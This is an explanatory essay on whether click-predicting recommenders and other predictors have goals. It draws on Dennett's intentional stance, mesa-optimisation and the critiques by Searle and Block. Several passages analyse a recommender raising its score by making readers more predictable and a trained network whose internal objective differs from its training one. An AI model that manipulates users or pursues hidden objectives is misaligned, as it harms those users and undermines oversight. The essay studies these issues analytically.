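# Apparent Goals in Predictive Systems and the Intentional Stance

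## Predictors, their training and the appearance of purpose

In machine learning, a predictor is a system trained to minimise the error of its predictions. Some predictors estimate how likely a person is to click on an article, and others predict the next word of a text. Accuracy is the only target this training sets. Still, people who use or study these systems often describe them as wanting things, and researchers in AI safety and philosophy disagree about in what ways that description is accurate.

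A news recommender is software that picks which articles each reader sees. Suppose engineers train one only to predict clicks. Over the following year, its readers move towards more extreme articles and opinions, and their clicks become easier to predict. To an observer, the recommender seems to have wanted more extreme readers and acted to get them.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made roughly this claim about real social media in the book *Human Compatible*. Russell argued that, for software that maximises clicks, the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" rather than to offer people what they like. On the Effective Altruism Forum, zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quoted the passage and accepted that a sophisticated enough system could do this, but doubted that it happens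 now. Changing people is hard, and the gain from doing it should be tiny compared with the gain from showing them things they already like to click. A commenter called reallyeli offered a more mundane explanation of the same change in preferences, in which nothing aims at the result. People click on extreme political content, so the software shows them more of it, and this makes them more extreme.

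Both explanations fit a readership that grows more extreme. To see where they differ, one has to know how engineers build such a system.

### From predicting clicks to choosing the news

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In the news example, it takes data about a reader and an article and outputs a probability, such as a 7% chance of a click. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the loss as a measure of how far a prediction is from the true answer. For yes-or-no outcomes, engineers commonly use log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With a 7% prediction, the loss is −ln(0.93), about 0.07, if the reader ignores the article, and −ln(0.07), about 2.66, if the reader clicks.

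Training lowers the loss. The procedure takes a batch of clicks from a large record of past ones, computes the loss on that batch, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller, and repeats with the next batch. The result is the trained model, and deployment means using it with live readers. Some companies train a model only once, while others keep retraining it on new clicks. Google calls the second kind a dynamic model.

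The model's predictions don't change what a reader sees until other software uses them to rank articles, which turns the model into a recommender. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the usual arrangement. A quick first step cuts the available posts down to a few hundred candidates. The model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each one, and the software sorts them, most likely first. Some companies have published parts of their ranking formulas. Companies also make adjustments, for instance to stop one prolific poster from filling the whole feed, but the core of the system is sorting posts by predicted engagement.

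Sorting creates a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs change people or the world and so change its later inputs. Readers can click only on what they see, what they see depends on the predictions, and their clicks become the data for later predictions. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) describes a loop in which a recommender's decisions can influence what users believe and prefer, which alters the feedback that the learning system receives.

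*From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) breaks this loop into three links: what people engage with affects what the software shows them, which affects what they think, which in turn affects what they engage with. The algorithm controls only the first link. The other two depend on human psychology and the rest of society. Stray and colleagues found studies supporting each link in at least some setting, often with small effects, but the studies measured such different things that their results could not be combined into evidence for a complete loop. The drifting readership in the news example is therefore a plausible supposition.

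### How accuracy can rise when no prediction improves

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) observe in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by getting better at predicting its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict.

Take 1,000 readers, and let the model guess each morning which headline each of them will click. Half are creatures of habit with strong political views, and the model is right about them 90% of the time. The other half read widely, and the model is right about them 60% of the time. Accuracy, the share of guesses that are correct, is

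0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75%.

Now angry stories climb to the top of the page because they get clicks, and many of the wide readers stop visiting. Once they make up only a fifth of the readership, accuracy is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

The model is no better than before at predicting either group. If all 500 habitual readers stay, the wide readers have fallen from 500 to 125, and the model makes 525 correct guesses each morning instead of 750. Its score has risen from 75% to 84%, even though the business has lost over a third of its readers.

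Accuracy can rise this way even if no readers leave. If 300 of the wide readers become habitual ones, habitual readers again make up four fifths of the total, and accuracy is again 84%. To reach 84% with the original readers, the engineers would have to raise the model's accuracy on the wide readers from 60% to 78%, which might take a great deal of work.

These percentages are higher than typical engagement rates. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, people on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that the software recommends, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. The mechanism doesn't depend on the exact numbers, but it does require some readers to be easier to predict than others, and the system's output to affect who the readers are or what they like. Krueger and colleagues call a change in a system's input data caused by its own outputs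 auto-induced distributional shift.

They also say that in news recommendation they would regard the second route as a form of cheating, and they trace the problem to how people specify the task. The engineers wanted high accuracy to come from better predictions for the readers they had, but the score measured only accuracy, however it was achieved. This shows that there is an incentive to change the readers, but it leaves open whether any part of the system responds to that incentive.

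### Four things that might have the aim

People say that "the algorithm" wants its readers to be extreme, but they don't specify what the algorithm is. The aim might belong to the designers, the training process, the trained model, or the loop formed by the model and its users. Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about another.

The designers are the easy case, since they are people and have goals in the ordinary sense. Companies want advertising revenue and returning customers, and perhaps some civic good as well. None of those helps software decide which post to show one person at one moment, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains, so engineers substitute something that they can measure at once, such as clicks. The substitute can yield results that look devious. The essay's example is the advertisement featuring earwax or toenail fungus. It is tempting to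 imagine somebody who enjoys disgusting millions of people. But clicks on advertisements are so rare that if one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the software registers a success, and it records nothing about everyone who recoiled. (Advertisers have noticed, and exploit it.)

Designers may bear some responsibility for changing people even if they never meant to. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that anyone who chooses which recommender to deploy is also choosing, at least implicitly, how it will influence its users. Their argument concerns what designers ought to foresee, and doesn't show that designers wanted those effects.

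The training process has an aim in a weaker, technical sense. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches through possibilities for those that score well by some objective represented inside it. Training qualifies because it searches through parameter settings for ones with low loss. In the news example, the result depends on how models are scored. If they are scored on a fixed record of last year's clicks, a model can't improve its score by driving readers away, because the readers in the record have already clicked. If the engineers instead run ten versions of the model on separate groups of readers for six months and keep the most accurate, they may well keep the version that lost its wide readers, even if nobody knows why it was the most accurate.

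Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is *optimised* to do from what it *optimises* for, if anything. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself does not search for anything. They place ordinary image classifiers in the same class. A click predictor could easily belong there too, as a function that maps readers and articles to probabilities and was shaped by a search that has since ended. Training can also produce a network that runs its own search, predicting the results of different plans and choosing among them. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser and stress that its objective may differ from the one used in training. Engineers cannot tell from low loss alone which kind of network they have.

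Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021), in *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, argue that a recommender and its users can together form a single goal-driven agent, much as ants form a colony. They point to the ESP game, in which randomly paired strangers score points by guessing the same label for a picture. The players want to win, and the system as a whole produces well-labelled images, whether or not the players know it. On their account, YouTube's recommender likewise steers towards engagement through millions of small choices that people make for their own reasons, and the intelligence lies in the interaction between the recommender and its users.

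Their standard for having a goal is low. An autonomous system has one if its choices achieve some outcome better than random choices would. They borrow a slogan from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer: "the purpose of a system is what it does." The slogan is useful for noticing that a loop can move steadily in a direction that none of its members chose, but it is less useful for the dispute between Russell and the sceptics. If the net effect of the news recommender is a more extreme readership, then extremism is its purpose by definition, and we can no longer distinguish a goal from a side effect.

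### Three questions about a goal

Whichever of the four is under discussion, "does it have a goal?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether a goal usefully describes the system's behaviour. A goal that does is an **as-if goal**, whether or not anything inside the system represents it. Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural objective as the objective its behaviour appears to optimise, and they note that even a brick arguably has one, which is to behave exactly like that brick. That goal isn't a useful description, because it predicts nothing that a description of the brick doesn't. For the news recommender, "it seeks predictable readers" would be useful if it let someone correctly forecast rankings that "it puts the likeliest clicks first" would get wrong. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of belief and desire, known as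 the intentional stance, is based on this kind of predictive success.

Another question is whether the system represents the goal internally. A **represented goal** is an internal state that stands for an outcome and steers the system's outputs towards it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes how recommenders can reconstruct something like a user's age, gender or race from viewing history, though no engineer asked for it. A news model might similarly contain a state that tracks how extreme a reader is, but that state would represent a fact about the reader, not a goal. To have a represented goal, the model would need a state that stands for a future condition, such as a readership with few wide readers left, and pushes the rankings towards bringing it about.

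Training a system only for prediction does not rule out represented goals. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes a similar point about beliefs, arguing that even if an algorithm only minimises a loss, some internal states might come to play the role of beliefs as a by-product. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, however, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) sort existing methods into those that infer goals from behaviour and those that probe a model's internals, and conclude that neither yields an objective measure of how goal-directed a system is. If they are right, the difference between as-if and represented goals still makes sense, but no instrument can detect it directly.

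The remaining question is whether the system would still pursue the goal in new circumstances. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program trained to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" fit its training behaviour equally well, but they imply different behaviour in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. They also offer evolution as a looser analogy, but warn against relying on it. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people in modern surroundings often decide to have no children, so whatever goals they have differ from what selection favoured.

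The same test can be applied to the news recommender by moving it to a country where angry stories still draw a few clicks but make readers erratic, while long, calm articles give them regular habits. A model that keeps putting angry stories first has a fixed tendency that happened to make its old readers predictable. A model that switched to the calm articles before those drew more clicks than the angry stories would be much harder to describe without mentioning a goal. The engineers would have to leave the model's parameters unchanged during the test. If they retrain it on the new readers, a switch is weak evidence about the model, because the training process may have produced it.

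## Dennett's intentional stance and what it adds to other explanations

Moving the news recommender to a new country tests whether describing it as having a goal helps us predict anything that a plainer description would miss. Dennett (1971) built a theory of belief and desire on such comparisons in *Intentional Systems*, which begins with someone who is playing chess against a computer and wants to guess its next move.

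### Three ways to guess a move

Someone playing against a chess computer could predict its moves by taking the **physical stance**, which means predicting what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. A player who knew the state of every circuit could trace the electricity from the keyboard through the machine until it printed a reply. This would succeed in principle, but it would take an absurd amount of work. The physical stance is the natural one when something breaks, so anyone can predict that an unplugged computer won't reply.

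With a copy of the program, the player could follow its instructions by hand instead. This is the **design stance**, in which we predict a system's behavior from what people built it to do, or what selection shaped it to do, assuming that it works. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) uses the example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by glancing at the dial, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. But if somebody pumps it full of liquid helium, we can no longer assume that it works and have to go back to physics.

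By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict in this way. A player's best hope was to work out the most sensible move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect the computer to make it. This is the **intentional stance**, which predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. (Philosophers use "intentional" to mean "about something", as a belief can be about a rook, rather than "deliberate".) The stance assumes that the system is well designed as well as working properly. If a chess program handles knights badly, the prediction will fail even though every instruction runs as written.

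Dennett treats the choice between stances as practical. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing chess against a computer, the design stance when improving its program and the physical stance when repairing the machine. A player who objects to ascribing desires to the computer can decline to do so, but Dennett expects that player to lose.

### How the strategy works

In Dennett's intentional strategy, the forecaster first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. The forecaster then works out what the agent ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will do what it ought to do given those beliefs and desires.

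The forecaster ascribes to the system all the true beliefs that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion. For desires, the forecaster starts with basic ones, such as people's desires for survival, food and comfort, and adds desires for whatever the system believes are the best means of satisfying those. Strange or self-destructive desires also need a special explanation.

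If a mouse can see a cat on its left and cheese on its right, it ought to believe that both are there. It also ought to want to eat and to avoid danger, so a forecaster can predict that it will go right. This prediction requires no knowledge of mouse brains or of this mouse's history, but it does require the mouse to act rationally on its beliefs and desires. If a mouse could believe that a cat was on the left, want to avoid cats and go left anyway, ascribing beliefs to it would predict nothing. Forecasters therefore start by assuming that a system is perfectly rational, and lower their estimate of its rationality when its behaviour forces them to.

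The intentional stance usually gives coarse predictions. In a typical chess position, only about half a dozen of the many legal moves are reasonable, and someone using the stance may not be able to predict which of those the player will choose. They can't predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but they can often predict which side the politician will take.

The intentional stance can also predict that a system will pursue a goal in a way nobody has yet seen it use. Dennett imagines a mouse trained with food to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose. An experimenter then moves the bar an inch further away. If the mouse had learned only a sequence of movements, it would take four steps and poke its nose into empty air. If it wants food and believes that pressing the bar brings food, it will take a fifth step. Dennett aimed the example at the behaviourist B.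 F. Skinner, who hoped to predict animals' behaviour without mentioning beliefs or desires.

### Thermostats and lecterns

The strategy works on a surprisingly wide range of things. We can say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. Dennett half-jokingly accepts this description. He concludes that a system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word" if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in many cases, a conclusion many philosophers find hard to accept.

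The beliefs we can attribute to a thermostat are minimal, however. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it is about heat in particular. Suppose engineers give it a camera and the ability to recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop around for fuel. With each addition, the device can do fewer other jobs without being rebuilt, and its internal states are tied more closely to the temperature of the room it heats. Dennett sees no point in this process at which real representation begins. A click predictor is harder to reuse than a thermostat because its parameters fit particular readers and articles, but its contact with the world is still narrow.

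Dennett grants a system beliefs when the intentional strategy works on it, and only then tries to interpret some of its internal states as representations. One might expect the reverse order when settling whether a system has a represented goal. For Dennett, a state is a representation because of the part it plays in regulating behaviour.

Dennett's theory attributes minds generously, but not to everything. We could suppose that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and this would correctly predict that it stays put. Dennett disqualifies the lectern because everyone already knew it would do nothing, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The brick in Hubinger and colleagues' discussion is disqualified for the same reason.

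Readers disagree about how much the theory commits them to. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe the stance as a practical strategy with no metaphysical implications. That fits Dennett's 1971 article, which dismisses the question of whether the chess computer really has beliefs, but not his 1981 article, which argues that being a believer consists only in being predictable through the intentional stance. Philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block deny that behaviour alone can settle whether something has beliefs.

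### Why Dennett denies that beliefs are a fiction

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection that Dennett took seriously. Suppose some Martians are such good physicists that they can predict everything people do from the motions of particles. To them we would be as simple as thermostats are to an engineer, and they would not need to ascribe beliefs to us. It would then seem that we have beliefs only relative to observers who can't predict our behavior without ascribing beliefs to us.

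Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of the broker's fingers on the telephone. But the broker could have made different movements, or a different broker could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been about the same. In each case somebody ordered 500 shares, but a Martian who sees only particles has no way to group the cases by that shared fact.

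In another scene, a Martian and a human listen to Mrs Gardner's side of a telephone call. They learn that her husband will be home within the hour, is bringing his boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction after calculating every turn and near-collision on the route. The human's success with so little information looks like magic to the Martian.

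Nozick's premise is that the Martians predict everything, so the argument shows only that they miss the generalisation that many different movements would have led to the same result. Observers with ordinary powers can't do the physics, so if they refuse to ascribe beliefs and desires, they lose the predictions as well.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, made the idea of an objective pattern more exact by borrowing from information theory. Picture 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones along each row, so that five black squares appear. Sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits, but the rule "ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer. If a few dots are smudged, the sender can state the rule and list the exceptions. Say that the rule costs 60 bits and each exception costs 10, which is enough to pick out one dot among 900. With 20 smudges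 the message is

60 + 20 × 10 = 260 bits.

With 84 or more smudges, this crude code is no shorter than the dot-by-dot list, though more efficient codes can still be shorter until nearly half the dots are wrong. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than that list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

On this view, beliefs and desires are a short, approximate description of behaviour. Dennett shows how much calculation such a description can save with the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. Every cell and every rule is visible to an observer. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer and play chess. Anyone who recognises that it is playing chess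 can predict its future by looking for White's best move, instead of updating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. These predictions sometimes fail, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and break the computer. They are still far more accurate than they could be if the observer had only imagined the chess.

The same behavior can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a third, Ella, in slightly different ways. Both usually predict her correctly, and when their predictions differ, each is sometimes right. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has identified her real beliefs. By the same reasoning, two analysts could ascribe different desires to one recommender system and both be right, if both kept predicting its behavior well.

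Successful prediction also reveals little about how a system works inside. Dennett expects that more than nine hundred of a thousand American mathematicians would answer thirty-five if asked what seven times five is. He needs no theory of the brain to predict this, so the prediction's success can't support one. He compares ascribing beliefs to taking out a loan of intelligence, which the theorist has to repay by finding a mechanism that produces the behavior without an intelligent agent inside it.

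### The news recommender under each stance

From the physical stance, the news recommender is electricity moving through chips, and about the only useful prediction we can make is that the site will go down if its data centre floods. We can predict much more from the design stance. The software sorts articles by predicted clicks, so a reader who always opens football stories will find football at the top. An engineer with access to the model can run it to get the exact order.

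One could also say that the recommender wants a click and believes that this reader likes football. This gives the same forecast as the design does, because each part of the description translates into the design. "Believes that a click is likely" means that the model outputs a high probability, and "wants a click" means that the software ranks the items with the highest probabilities first. The desire adds nothing to the forecast, just as the lectern's wish to stay put added nothing.

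The desire that worries Russell is a different one. Suppose that each morning the software picks the lead story for one reader, who has a 7% chance of clicking on a calm story and a 5% chance of clicking on an angry one. Suppose also that after two weeks of angry stories the reader would acquire a taste for them and click on 10%. Over 100 days, calm stories would bring in

100 × 7% = 7 clicks.

Angry stories would bring in

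14 × 5% + 86 × 10% = 9.3 clicks.

A recommender with the goal of getting as many clicks as possible over the whole period would start with angry stories, even though they would get few clicks for the first two weeks. One that sorts stories by their chance of being clicked today would start with calm stories and never gather the data showing that angry stories would have earned more clicks overall.

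| Stance | What the forecaster relies on | Forecast for the first morning |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The state of the chips and the laws of physics | The exact page in principle, almost nothing in practice |
| Design | The software puts the likeliest click first | Calm story |
| Intentional: it wants a click today | The same fact, restated as a desire | Calm story |
| Intentional: it wants clicks over 100 days | It sacrifices clicks now to change the reader | Angry story |

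Only the desire in the last row gives a different prediction from the design stance, so only that desire could add anything to it. Even that difference lasts only two weeks. After that, the angry story is the most likely to be clicked, and every description that gives a usable prediction predicts that it will come first. An observer who starts watching in the third week and sees only angry stories can't tell from this which desire to ascribe, if any.

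Even two weeks of unpopular angry stories would be weak evidence of a long-term desire, because there could be an ordinary explanation. Engineers sometimes show people unlikely articles on purpose to collect data on those articles, and companies adjust rankings for other reasons. A forecaster who knew about such a rule could add it to the design description and predict the angry stories without mentioning a desire.

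Dennett's mouse example suggests a harder test, in which the engineers remove every angry story from the pool without changing the model's parameters. If the software only ranks articles by their chance of being clicked today, it will lead with whichever remaining article is most likely to be clicked. If it is pursuing clicks over 100 days, it should find another way to get them, perhaps by leading with a daily quiz that few people open at first but that brings them back every morning. Someone who had ascribed the long-term desire to the software could predict the quiz before the software had ever led with one, which they could not do from the design description "it favours angry stories".

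Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs also requires that the system's experience has made the relevant truth available. A model trained only on separate clicks, with nothing to connect a reader's clicks in January to the same reader's clicks in March, has had no chance to learn that angry stories form habits. Anyone who ascribed that belief to it would need a special explanation of where it came from.

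The usefulness of the intentional stance also depends on who is forecasting. A journalist with no access to the software may find that "it wants me angry" is the best forecast available, while the company's engineers can run the model. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for people who work on AI safety, recommends that they stop debating whether a system is an agent and ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one, given the information they have. This is good advice, but the journalist's best forecast may still be worse than the engineers', so its success is a poor reason for the engineers to start talking about what the software wants.

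Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that the intentional stance works only for someone who already knows which goals a system is likely to have. With animals, we can infer those goals from natural selection. Dennett argues that even on a distant planet, one could guess what the inhabitants want from what they need to survive and reproduce. Nobody has a comparable list for a neural network with a trillion parameters. Training selects for accurate predictions, which suggests that a predictor should want accuracy, but this leaves open whether it should want to be accurate about the next click or over the coming year. The second aim could give it a reason to change its readers. One reader replied to Ngo that goals are compact, so there can't be very many to consider. That shortens the list but doesn't determine the time horizon, since "a click today" and "clicks over 100 days"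 are both compact.

### How easily people see purpose

Readers usually suspect a recommender of wanting something because its behaviour looks purposeful to them, and they have seldom run tests like these. The more often people get that impression when there is no purpose, the weaker it is as evidence.

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduate women a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The researchers made the film by shifting cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. They asked 34 of the women to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, mostly people, and 19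 told a connected story. In one typical account, two men fight over a woman, who escapes with the one she prefers.

Two further groups provide weaker evidence of what people see unprompted. The researchers told 36 women to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, and 35 of them called the large triangle something like aggressive or bad-tempered. Another 44 watched the film backwards and were asked what kind of person each shape was. All but two of them still described human actions.

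These viewers' response was reasonable. Even Heider and Simmel wrote that the triangles "fight" and that one "chases" the disc, because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow. Dennett counts that kind of simplification as a sign of a real pattern. The pattern was in the film because two psychologists had arranged the cardboard that way, and the triangle had no goal. Arbitrary movements would presumably produce fewer stories. Still, since 33 of 34 people saw living things in moving cardboard, the impression that a recommender is pursuing a goal is weak evidence that it is.

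People are more hesitant to attribute mental states to robots. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) gave 106 Italian speakers 34 short photo stories about iCub, a humanoid robot. Each story had a slider between a mechanical explanation (e.g. the robot is calibrating) and a mental one (e.g. it is curious). The answers leaned towards the mechanical explanation, but a substantial number favoured the mental one. Participants might not have thought of a mental explanation if the slider hadn't offered one, so the study shows only which explanations people will accept.

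The two kinds of explanation were also hard to distinguish. Before the study, 14 philosophy graduates rated the sentences from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 10 (wholly mental), without seeing pictures or being told about a robot. The sentences meant to sound mechanical averaged 4.3, and the researchers had to rewrite 15 pairs.

*Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* describes other surveys in which people rated a robot's behaviour as about as intentional as the same behaviour in a human. Those participants judged written scenarios or pictures, and they may react differently to a robot in the room.

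The temptation is probably stronger with chatbots, because until recently only people could hold a varied conversation. Users of Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding because of fairly superficial cues. Freire and colleagues compare the effect to seeing faces in clouds. Their review reports that many users are willing to attribute some degree of conscious experience to language models, and that more frequent users do so more. This bears only loosely on goals, since a thing could have a purpose without any experience. The link with frequent use may also arise because people who already feel that a model is conscious use it more.

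Some people also see minds in machines more readily than others do. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) presents a test that measures this difference for robots. If the difference extends to recommenders, two people could watch the same feed for a year and disagree about its goals, even if they noticed the same things in its rankings.

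## Objections: what useful talk of goals may leave out

Suppose two people who disagree about a feed run careful tests and both conclude that "it wants clicks over 100 days" predicts the recommender's rankings better than any description of its design, even in new situations. For Dennett, enough success of this kind is all there is to having the desire. John Searle and Ned Block would reply, for different reasons, that the recommender might still want nothing.

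### Thirsty lawns and thirsty people

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle compares three remarks about thirst. "I am thirsty" is true because the speaker has a feeling that involves a desire to drink. "My lawn is thirsty" means only that the lawn lacks water, which would make a person thirsty. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way. Searle calls the speaker's thirst intrinsic intentionality and the sentence's meaning derived intentionality. He calls the lawn's thirst as-if, by which he means that the lawn has no intentionality at all. "As-if" is weaker in the term "as-if goal", which leaves open whether the system represents the goal.

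Searle is happy to say figuratively that his thermostat perceives changes in temperature, but he thinks it is a mistake to take such remarks literally. He quotes a pharmacology article that calls the gut "a highly intelligent organ" with "highly developed decision making ability", and challenges anyone to treat the gut's decisions in real life as no different from the brain's.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies the distinction to language models. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake. Keshet argues that any meaning in a next-word predictor's outputs likewise comes from people's interpretation.

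Searle's argument that meaning in machines is derived from people's intentions is easier to accept for a model's text than for its internal states. A thermometer's scale has meaning because someone marked it, but nobody asked for the internal patterns that recommender systems use to track readers' ages, so those patterns can't have got their meaning from anyone's intention. Searle could still call their meaning "as-if", as when we say a lawn is thirsty, but unlike the lawn's thirst, such a pattern may change what the system does because of what it tracks.

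Dennett declines to sort real believers from things that are merely convenient to treat as believers, because he thinks the sorting would either never end or end arbitrarily. Christian List takes a middle position in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treating the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency, not as its definition. He also rejects the argument that an AI system can't be an agent because it is only an algorithm. A voter's brain is only neurons at one level of description, but the voter still has preferences. List's position suits predictive systems better than Dennett's because it allows that a forecast might succeed by assuming a goal even when the system has none.

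### A stone that wants to fall

Searle also argues that without the distinction, everything in the universe would have a mind. Everything follows laws of nature, and so behaves as if it were following a rule or pursuing a project. A falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following the rule S = ½gt² to get there. The worry has a mathematical counterpart, since any behaviour maximises some objective.

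Dennett's answer about the lectern also applies to the stone. We can use the formula to calculate that the stone will fall about 20 metres in two seconds, but if we attribute a desire to the stone, we can predict only that it will go down, which we already knew.

Lightning is a harder case. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. Giving the lightning a better path therefore protects a water pump. A homeowner can follow this sound advice without knowing any physics. Dennett admits that his list of examples includes metaphors and perhaps "outright frauds", but points out that the strategy works on them at least a little.

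Biologists and philosophers have tried to distinguish goal-directed systems from others more sharply. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, reviews the attempt by the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who looked for two properties. A system has plasticity if it can reach the same end from different starting points and by different routes, and persistence if it stays on course when disturbed. A marble in a bowl seems to have both, since it comes to rest at the bottom wherever it is released and returns there after a nudge. To exclude the marble, Nagel needed a further condition, which Okasha finds somewhat obscure.

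A recommender's feedback loop could work like the bowl. Whatever mixture of readers a site starts with, the loop might move them towards extreme articles, and do so again after the editors run a month of calm ones. That would show that the readership has a stable resting point, but it would be only weak evidence that anything is steering the readership there.

### Conversation from a list

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation although only one of them thinks. He asks us to consider the finite number of conversations that people could type in an hour. A large team picks out all those in which one party always replies sensibly and stores them in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. The judge answers,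 and the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences.

Block's machine could talk sensibly for an hour about anything, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. Block compares the machine to a man who seems brilliant at chess to anyone who doesn't know that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

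Block's subject is intelligence, but the example carries over to goals. Imagine a table that picks one lead story a day for one reader. It needs an entry for every possible record of clicks so far, which over 100 days comes to

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁹ = 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ entries.

To get as many clicks as possible over the 100 days, a team fills in a table with the best story for each record. The table will lead with unpopular angry stories for two weeks if that brings enough extra clicks later. If the team also prepared entries for a site with no angry stories, the table will switch to the daily quiz, and so pass the test that was supposed to reveal a long-term desire. Yet nothing in the table represents a future click or compares two plans, because the team did all of that before the first morning.

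The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a thing. Block works through the numbers for conversation. There are roughly 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100, the number of possible conversations is

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were trying to say what intelligence is. Against a definition, that is a fair answer.

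The objection matters less for real machines, which must use something far shorter than the list. One could amend the behavioural definition to require that the system be far shorter than the list, but Block points out that this adds a condition on what happens inside the system, which was his point. The objection is less damaging to Dennett than to a strict behaviourist, because Dennett argues that reliable prediction across many situations puts "a severe constraint on the internal constitution" of a believer, since only a richly organised system could remain predictable across them.

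Block also thinks a machine can be intelligent even though people built it. If its makers give it general ways to learn and solve problems, the intelligence it shows is its own. A trained network could store some of its responses and work out others. Its behaviour on familiar cases won't show which responses it stored, so a test has to use cases that the training didn't cover.

### Goals inside the system

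If what happens inside a system matters, we need to know what to look for there. Realists about representation hold that internal states really can stand for things, and they look for represented goals. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, contrasts this with instrumentalist accounts, on which to represent a goal is to show the right pattern of behaviour. In *Representation and Agency*, a summary of the argument, Shea calls what the behavioural accounts describe "outcome-directedness" and what the realist accounts describe "goal-directedness". The lookup table for clicks would be outcome-directed but not goal-directed.

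Shea argues that realists usually leave out a requirement built into Dennett's account of the intentional stance, that a system's beliefs and desires must together make sense of what it does. If the system keeps undoing its own work, no set of beliefs and desires will predict it well. A realist who finds one state that represents clicks and another that represents subscriptions has not yet shown how the two fit together.

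Suppose a recommender contains both states. On Monday it gives up ten clicks to keep one subscriber, and on Tuesday it gives up one subscriber to gain five clicks. Each choice served a goal that the system represents, but together they left it with the same number of subscribers and five fewer clicks than if it had made neither trade.

Shea gives the example of a person at a buffet who wants both food and the respect of friends, and so doesn't gorge. To get enough of both, the person has to weigh one against the other in a fairly stable way. Shea concludes that mechanisms for this weighing are part of what makes a system an agent, and that a system needs them more as it gets better at pursuing individual goals, because it has more ways to undermine its own efforts. The requirement is a matter of degree, since people are often incoherent too.

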